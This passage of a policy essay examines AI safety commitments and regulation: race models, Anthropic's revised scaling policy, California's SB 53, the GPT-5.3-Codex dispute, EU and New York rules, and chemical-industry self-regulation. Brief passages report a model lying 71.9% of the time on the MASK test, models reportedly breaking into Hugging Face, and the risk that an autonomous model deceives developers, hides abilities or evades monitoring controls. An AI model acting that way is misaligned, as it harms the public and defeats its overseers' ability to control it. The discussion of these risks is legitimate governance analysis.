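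*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds time and the possibility of getting caught. Two developers work through a number of rounds towards a large prize and share a smaller market income along the way. A careful developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. A careless one avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed s, but it loses everything to a disaster with probability p. In each round it also risks being caught and losing that round's income. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most, and the researchers calculate which behaviour a population of them settles into.

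When the prize is large and close, the income along the way hardly matters, and two thresholds for p, the probability that carelessness leads to disaster, can be worked out from the prize alone. If everyone is careless, development is s times faster and each developer earns s times as much as if everyone were careful, but only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better with universal safety when p is above 1 − 1/s. Safe behaviour spreads only at a much higher risk, when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). This is because a careless developer takes the entire prize from a careful rival and half of it from a careless one, while a careful developer gets half from a careful rival and nothing from a careless one. Added up over both kinds of rival, carelessness earns three times as much before allowing for speed and disasters.

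If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast, a risk of disaster from carelessness above 78% is enough to make developers careful. Han and colleagues call the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone, where nearly all developers are careless even though all of them would be better off if everyone were safe. Below 33%, carelessness is best for the group as well, and a rule against it would make developers worse off. The dilemma zone grows with more than two developers, because at least one of them is more likely to cut corners and win.

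Detection does little to deter carelessness in a short race. In one example with a 60% risk of disaster, a careless developer faces a 50% chance of detection in every round, and carelessness still takes over. The developer loses a share of a market worth 4 each time it is caught, but the prize for winning the race is 10,000. In a long race the regular income matters more, so detection and the threat of retaliation do restrain developers, as in the repeated version of the two-firm game.

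Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff to the developers, including when the developers share the damage among themselves, so their 33% threshold isn't a guide to how much risk the public should accept. In a model that counted deaths outside the industry, the threshold would be far lower and much of the zone where they advise against regulation would disappear.

### When does a pledge do better than a blanket mandate?

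Punishing all careless developers helps in the dilemma zone but suppresses useful work where the risk is low, so a regulator who doesn't know which zone a technology is in can't tell whether punishment will help. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting two developers choose whether to pledge to act safely before they race. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer that refuses can take risks without sanction. If one pledges and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though a partner that does so also slows itself down.

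The researchers let five strategies compete:

- refuse to pledge, and take risks openly
- refuse to pledge, but act safely anyway
- pledge, then cheat
- pledge and act safely, but leave punishment to others
- pledge, act safely and punish cheats

When the risk of disaster is low, developers who openly take risks dominate, and this is the best outcome for developers at that level of risk. At intermediate risk, developers who pledge and punish dominate, and at high risk most developers act safely without a pledge. Blanket punishment causes too much caution at low risk if it is effective and punishers lose little by using it. Otherwise, it leaves too much carelessness in the dilemma zone.

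In the two-firm game, firms gain by signing and following a voluntary standard if the penalty for breaking their pledge is large enough. Suppose each firm pledges to comply as long as the other signs too, and the penalty for breaking the pledge is 20. If both sign and comply, they get 40 each. A firm that signs and cheats gets 55 − 20 = 35. If one firm refuses to sign, the other is released from its pledge, so both skip the standard and get 35 each. Signing and complying is therefore the best choice, even though no law requires either firm to sign. But if the penalty is only 5, a cheat gets 50, and the pledge no longer deters cheating. Han and colleagues find the same thing in their larger model, where cheats can persist when punishing them slows the punisher as much as the cheat.

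A voluntary pledge does better than a blanket mandate only under fairly narrow conditions. The regulator must be unable to tell dangerous work from safe work, since otherwise it could write a mandate that covers only the dangerous kind. Firms must know who has signed and who has cheated, and they must be willing to drop their own precautions if a rival won't sign. Someone must be able to punish cheats without losing much by it. Most of the harm must also fall on the developers themselves, because firms that refuse to sign remain free to take risks.

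This result doesn't support promises like the Accord, because in the 2021 model only joining is voluntary. Once a developer has joined, it faces a sanction for breaking its word, and Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to guarantee that sanction. The White House commitments of 2023 and the Accord have no such sanction, so they look more like the pledge that a developer loses 5 by breaking.

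### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was one of the most demanding promises any developer had made. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place before it went further. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this could require Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge.

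The pledge had never been strictly unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes an escape clause in a footnote to the policy. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

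Anthropic's main reason for the change matches the two-firm game. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the change was "driven by a collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The careful developer corresponds to the firm in the game that complies alone and gets 20. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

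Anthropic gave other reasons that don't depend on competition. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some protections that the old policy seemed to require may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

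Karnofsky adds that the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgement, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that it hadn't. Any heavy penalty that depends on a firm's own findings has the same serious problem, because it gives the firm a reason not to find anything.

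The new policy keeps some conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all of its closest rivals can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection and delay until it does. These promises fit the models well. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a firm with a large lead can take precautions and still win, and in a repeated game, matching careful rivals sustains cooperation. But Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in, and nobody punishes it if it judges wrongly. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy began with strong protections and allowed Anthropic to lower them if rivals were lax, while the new one begins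 with weaker protections and strengthens them if rivals are careful or Anthropic is clearly ahead. When the evidence about rivals is poor, the starting point probably determines how much protection Anthropic ends up with.

Karnofsky rejects the idea that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity. That behavior alone doesn't refute the idea, since a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a careful rival. His objection is stronger if those companies would rather race even when everyone else is willing to stop. Suppose a firm expects to lose only 5 from skipping safety, instead of 15. It gets 45 if both firms skip and 40 if both comply, so it would turn down even a well-enforced pledge. Only a mandate could make it comply, and the expected penalty would have to be 25.

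Critics mostly accept that the competitive pressure is real. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary from April 2026, thanks Anthropic for saying in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. He still thinks that it broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes it harder for developers and governments to trust each other later. Williams and Freund worry that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic wouldn't have followed, and they came to see the change more favorably as they studied it.

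Mowshowitz's point about trust seems right to me as a matter of incentives, and the timing supports it.

According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Anthropic rewrote the policy before that happened, so the pledge lasted only while it was easy to keep. Anthropic had made an earlier, smaller promise in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. When it released its first third-level model in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped the full commitment and had discussed the change only in a marked-up document linked from its website. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

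The next event fits the two-firm game less well. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one from November to January. No law required this, and Amodei called the six-week training delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He admitted that the setbacks had led to "costly delays", less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

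The year's break-ins may have raised the loss a careless developer expects. In the game, a firm complies whatever its rival does once its own expected loss from carelessness passes 30. Another possible explanation is that six weeks is a small burden compared with the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared under the old policy. Amodei's position is consistent with both. In the same essay, he called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" and asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, which would also bind his competitors.

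## Do AI firms comply more once a standard becomes law?

Amodei wants rules that also bind his competitors, and California has had such rules since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In the law's first year, the large developers published more about their safety plans. It is much harder to tell whether they followed those plans more closely, and the best-known dispute so far was essentially about two readings of one line in a table.

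### What SB 53 requires

The text of the law, as AGORA reproduces it, contains four main duties, which fall most heavily on the largest frontier developers.

| Duty | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Review it every year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public sees the framework, but not whether the developer follows it |
| Report on each new or substantially modified model | Before release or at the same time | The public, with redactions |
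| Report critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State officials; the public gets a yearly anonymised summary |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | State officials only |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. But a developer only has to describe its approach to each, and the law sets no minimum standard. A developer that rarely uses outside assessors could probably meet that requirement by saying so.

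All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. The largest must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, as long as they explain the redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

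A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so one that monitors its models badly can report very late and still meet the deadline. The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, and not necessarily to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the other reports.

The private summaries may be the most informative of the four, because companies now use their most capable models internally before anyone else has them. However, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what developers should disclose about this internal use. They suggest covering the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards around them and who is in charge. California exempts the summaries from its public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether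 companies submit them or whether they are thorough.

Outsiders can therefore easily check only whether a developer has published a framework and whether it published a report with each new model. The duty to follow the framework matters more for safety, but SB 53 provides no audits or inspections to enforce it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's case against copying the law nationally, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes the law for producing "disclosure of intentions" but no verified compliance.

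### What developers published before and after January 2026

Much of what SB 53 requires was already normal among the leading companies, as Anthropic acknowledged when it endorsed the bill. Besides their frameworks, most published system cards, which the law accepts in place of a separate model report.

The most visible change is that firms now publish documents written specifically to satisfy the law. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, publishing its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. The fuller frameworks that the Future of Life Institute noted in July came out as American and European deadlines approached, but the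 institute judged that they had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

No independent assessment of first-year compliance with SB 53 seems to exist yet. The closest is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which studied how the 12 companies with published frameworks revise them, tracing 710 commitments through every public version Zhu could retrieve. For 64% of material changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the general subject counts as disclosure.

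Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70% of weakenings out of their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of strengthenings. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually. No second person coded them independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The gap between the strict and lenient figures also shows how much the results depend on what counts as telling the reader about a change.

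The study covers revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect, but Zhu doesn't compare the two periods. The law would allow most of this to continue, because the justification a developer publishes with a modified framework doesn't have to list the changes. A developer could weaken a dozen commitments and publish only a paragraph about "evolving best practice". Zhu proposes requiring a list of changes as well.

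Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is easier to check than its Frontier Compliance Framework, which exists to satisfy the law. Zhu found that the company had published a full marked-up comparison with every revision of the voluntary policy since version 2.2. The legal framework had a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal, so readers could not confirm the reported changes there.

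A before-and-after comparison can't show that SB 53 caused any of these changes. The law took effect for all the leading American developers on the same day, so there are no similar uncovered companies to compare them with. European rules were arriving at the same time, and OpenAI wrote a single document for both sets of rules. The summer's break-ins gave companies another reason to publish more. Their models also became much more capable during the year, which would probably have led to longer frameworks even without the law.

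The comparison also cannot show whether conduct improved. Outsiders had no good measurements of conduct in 2025, and the summaries that might provide some in 2026 are confidential. A rise in alleged violations would be hard to interpret, because watchdogs have more reason to look for breaches once they are illegal and might find more even if companies were behaving better.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

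OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the allegation as a possible first test of SB 53.

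Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in this category. For large-scale use of a High model inside the company, the framework's rule is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These safeguards protect against the model deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging their work, and are separate from the safeguards that stop customers from misusing it.

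In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had "recently realized" the wording of this condition was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability, so the safeguards weren't required, and it told Nolan it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

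The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring column of the table, where OpenAI describes the risks and explains that a model with both abilities could get around the controls that confine and monitor it. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading is therefore possible if the safeguard responds to that particular risk. A later table gives this reading some support, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as the response when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category.

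That later table is also a problem for OpenAI. If long-range autonomy was always necessary, the separate line under cybersecurity would add very little, because the general rule already covers a model with both abilities. The plainer reading is that cyber capability is enough on its own. An April 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said this was "probably" what the line meant. The hedge is some evidence that the text wasn't perfectly clear, but the commentary also shows that an outsider with no stake in the later dispute had agreed with the critics' interpretation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

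Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands, and on the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release, saw it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

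OpenAI's condition for requiring the safeguards had two parts, High capability in cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It couldn't rule out long-range autonomy with a robust test either, but it treated that part as unmet because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards.

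OpenAI probably didn't have the safeguards for internal use. It had been monitoring its staff's use of the model for signs of misbehaviour, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on those safeguards. So whether OpenAI broke its framework depends almost entirely on which reading of the framework is correct. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

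No one with the authority to settle the question has done so. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether the same safeguards were in place. In November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. But the state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has ruled on them, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

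The Midas Project found similar cases at other companies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the project's own account, describes one at Google. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February, a week after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro. The project inferred from this that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

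SB 53 doesn't settle disputes over whether a modified model needs a new report, because each developer describes in its own framework how it decides this.

A case from before the law is similar. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. In all three cases the company argued that its rule, properly understood, didn't cover the model. Three cases at three companies can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that legal force has made companies interpret their own promises more strictly.

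### Do companies write vaguer plans once the plans bind them?

A law that makes firms follow their own plans gives them a reason to keep specific promises out of the legally binding document, because specific promises are easier to break than vague ones. At least two firms seem to have done this.

In December 2025, Anthropic said its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go further than the law. Gallagher considers the compliance framework significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their transparency practices. That protection didn't cover Anthropic's pause pledge, which the company openly dropped from its voluntary policy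 two months later.

OpenAI's two documents allow a closer comparison because they describe some of the same capabilities in almost the same words. OpenAI names one of them, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
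| Model that automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets | "High": lists security controls, safeguards against misuse and safeguards against misalignment | "Tier 2": no list of safeguards for the tier; OpenAI applies "appropriate" ones |
| Model that devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | "Critical": halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Tier 3": no rule about halting development; a general rule against deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
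| Manipulation of the public | Not a category | Included, but exploratory |
| Changes | Changes in a new version appear in a change log | Changes and justifications within 30 days of a material update |

The newer document has no equivalent of the rule at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If the same argument arose now, critics would be citing a promise in a framework that OpenAI presents as its own practice, some of which goes beyond the law. OpenAI could still face trouble for a misleading statement about its safety practices, but it would be harder to accuse it of failing to follow its SB 53 framework.

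A firm can have innocent reasons to write a separate document. The legal definitions differ from OpenAI's, as the first row shows, so the newer framework covers much smaller disasters. It also has to satisfy European rules on manipulation. And a firm might reasonably worry that putting all its internal targets into a legal document would prevent it from experimenting with ambitious ones. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

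Those reasons explain why there are two documents, but not why the binding one has weaker rules for the same capability. Voluntary frameworks were already vague, so the law didn't create the problem. But Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest-scoring frameworks in SaferAI's assessment, so the split matters more at those companies than at one with few specific promises. The split could also weaken the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows its compliance framework, because the document is easy to comply with.

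### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out the AI Act's broad duties in more detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

Stelling and colleagues explain that signing gives a firm a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission also offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than firms that have to argue their own case. Signatories still have to do what they signed up to, but they know roughly what the regulator will ask about.

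Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts, especially those on copyright, would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act itself. The second objection has some merit in principle, because a voluntary guide to a law shouldn't add duties that legislators didn't pass. It is less persuasive as a reason for not signing the safety chapter, which even xAI accepted. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but by not signing it kept the freedom to choose how.

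Whether a company signed the Code doesn't seem to predict much about what it publishes. Meta, which had signed nothing, published a fuller framework and was the only company whose grade rose in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 review. Mistral signed all three chapters, but the institute was still urging it to publish a framework a year later. That doesn't prove that Mistral broke the Code, because signatories give their frameworks and each update to the EU's AI Office, as Zhu describes, and the public may get only a summary. Mistral could also argue that its models fall outside the safety chapter.

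This arrangement gives the regulator more information than California's does and the public somewhat less. For European purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework is only the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI keeps. In the summary, OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and to drafting a plan to fix any failure to follow the Code that it identifies. The AI Office can judge whether OpenAI does these things, but outsiders mostly can't. The Act scheduled the Commission's powers to enforce these duties to begin in August 2026, so the Code has had a credible threat of enforcement behind it for only a few months.

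### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 provides a longer record. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that they use the tools. These employers include large and small companies that mostly buy AI from someone else, so they differ from frontier developers. But the duty to publish is simple, and in principle anyone can check online whether an employer has met it.

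Wright, Muenster and colleagues tried to measure compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 in *Null Compliance* (2024). Student investigators searched the websites of several hundred employers, as a job applicant would, for the bias audits and notices that the law requires of employers using automated hiring tools. They found audits at only a small minority of the employers and notices at even fewer.

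The researchers explain that the data can't show that most employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may not use such a tool. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

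A low count of published audits doesn't establish low compliance, because investigators don't know how many employers the law covers. Suppose they check 100 employers and find 5 audits. If only those 5 use a tool that the law covers, the compliance rate is 100%, but if 50 do, it is 10%. Checking more websites wouldn't narrow this range. The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of them showed results that would pass the usual rule of thumb for discrimination, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

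A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received hardly any. The department had reviewed a group of employers itself and found almost nothing wrong. When the state's auditors examined the same employers, they found many more possible violations. This is stronger evidence than the website count that some employers were not complying, although the auditors too could identify only possible violations.

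The complaint system was likely to work poorly, because rejected applicants usually don't know that an algorithm was involved, let alone whether anyone audited it. California's law has a similar weakness, since a developer's own employees are the people best placed to notice that it has ignored its framework.

The problem of scope transfers less directly to SB 53, which covers so few companies, on such measurable criteria, that there's little doubt about whether OpenAI or Google is one of them. The uncertainty is over whether a particular safeguard or evaluation applies to a particular model. When OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, it made much the same kind of judgement as an employer that decides its hiring software only advises the recruiter. But OpenAI, unlike the employer, published its reasoning, so outsiders could dispute it.

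## What have other industries learned from voluntary programmes and mandates?

AI safety rules are too new, and cover too few firms, for anyone to compare developers that follow them with similar developers that don't. Chemical companies and factories have had both voluntary programmes and mandates for decades, and regulators collect data on some of the effects, such as toxic emissions. Researchers have used such data to compare firms in a programme with firms outside it. Their findings suggest that voluntary programmes can improve conduct, but mostly where outsiders check the firms and a regulator is already watching them.

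### Who joins a voluntary programme?

Comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members can mislead because firms choose whether to join, a problem economists call selection. Suppose an industry has 50 careful plants that break the rules twice a year and 50 careless ones that break them ten times. If only the careful plants join, members average two violations and non-members ten, even if the programme changes nothing. If only the careless plants join and the programme cuts their violations from ten to seven, members still average five more violations than non-members.

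Careful firms join voluntary programmes because they already do most of what membership requires. This is probably why the first signatories of the 2023 White House commitments scored so well. Careless firms may join to hide poor practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes membership as a possible "smoke screen", because customers and campaigners find it harder to tell good firms from bad ones when all of them follow the same code on paper. After an accident, a member can also argue that it was following accepted practice. Once outside pressure eases, the firm may do less than it did before it joined.

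### Dirtier firms joined Responsible Care

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association adopted in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes of practice. The codes listed what firms had to do but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a firm could arguably have met by using less office paper.

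The researchers had data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 American chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which about 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. For each plant, they added up the toxic chemicals it reported releasing, weighted by how dangerous they were, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size making similar products. They then tested whether members improved faster than non-members. Comparing improvement avoids penalising the programme for having attracted firms that already polluted heavily. Members were larger and better known than other firms, but they also polluted more than expected for their size and sector.

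Responsible Care members didn't improve faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models, they improved significantly more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant. That estimate relies only on the fairly small number of firms that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore much better evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed members down.

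The figures from before and after the programme began are more striking. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. The gap is smaller when calculated from individual plants, at roughly 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could have truthfully advertised large cuts by its members. Without non-members for comparison, nobody would have known that the programme probably didn't cause those cuts.

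One weakness is that members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start and left them less room for real improvement. The programme may also have raised standards everywhere by drawing attention to the firms that hadn't joined, in which case the comparison would understate its value. The study covers only routine pollution, although the codes also dealt with accidents. King and Lenox left accidents out because they happen too rarely to be a good measure of any particular firm.

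The association had few ways to make members follow the codes, and one board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent in the results, signed by its chief executive. The official policy was to expel persistent offenders, but the association had never expelled anyone for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

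The industry eventually tightened the programme. Responding to the research, it said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had directly helped improve Responsible Care.

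### Do outside audits make the difference?

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management that predates the related AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. To be certified, a plant reviews its environmental practices, writes an action plan, assigns responsibilities and sets up a way to correct problems. It doesn't have to show that it pollutes less or obeys the law more often, but outside auditors normally check the system and return every year.

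Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested whether certified plants complied better with clean-air law. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each of 3,709 American plants, 151 of them certified by December 2001, spent out of compliance. To account for selection, they first estimated how likely each plant was to seek a certificate, given its size, emissions, past violations, inspections and location, and then used that estimate to adjust the comparison.

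The plants most likely to join the programme had been out of compliance about half the time in the mid-1990s. They were nearly twice as likely to join as plants that had always or never complied. Plants that regulators inspected more often were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a good reputation with inspectors.

After adjustment for which plants chose to join, certified plants spent 7.7 percentage points less time out of compliance than they otherwise would have, or about four weeks a year. Without the adjustment, the gap was only 1.1 points, with certified plants out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the rest 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment, which implies that these plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without certification. This is plausible if plants that struggled to comply were more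 likely to join. But the estimate assumes that a plant's emissions affect whether it joins and don't otherwise affect its compliance. Potoski and Prakash say that the result doesn't depend on this assumption and that simpler models also find a benefit, but they don't report its size in those models.

The paper's summary table also gives an unadjusted average of 11.4% for all the plants, which can't be right if the 96% without certificates averaged 12.5%. Membership is timed imprecisely too, because a plant certified late in 2001 counts as a member for both years. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than its size.

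Potoski and Prakash suspect that the management system helps plants that break rules out of ignorance, while the audit catches those that break them deliberately. Managers and regulators said much the same about audits in interviews, but the study didn't test the idea. It would explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, which also asked firms to set up management systems but let them assess their own compliance. However, the Responsible Care study measured pollution and the ISO 14001 study measured legal compliance, and a plant can obey every rule and still pollute heavily. Prakash and Potoski's later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, partly fills this gap, as it finds that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average.

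### When do firms keep a promise to police themselves?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. This allows a comparison of plants that made similar promises in different circumstances.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of penalties, possibly because such promises are mainly a way to make the threat go away. Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep their word, which weakens the case that voluntary programmes will reform the worst firms. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement.

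The main weakness is that regulators don't choose whom to watch at random. The true effect of surveillance could be larger than it looks if they concentrate on plants they already distrust, or smaller if they concentrate on big, prominent plants with good environmental staff.

### What happens when inspectors choose at random?

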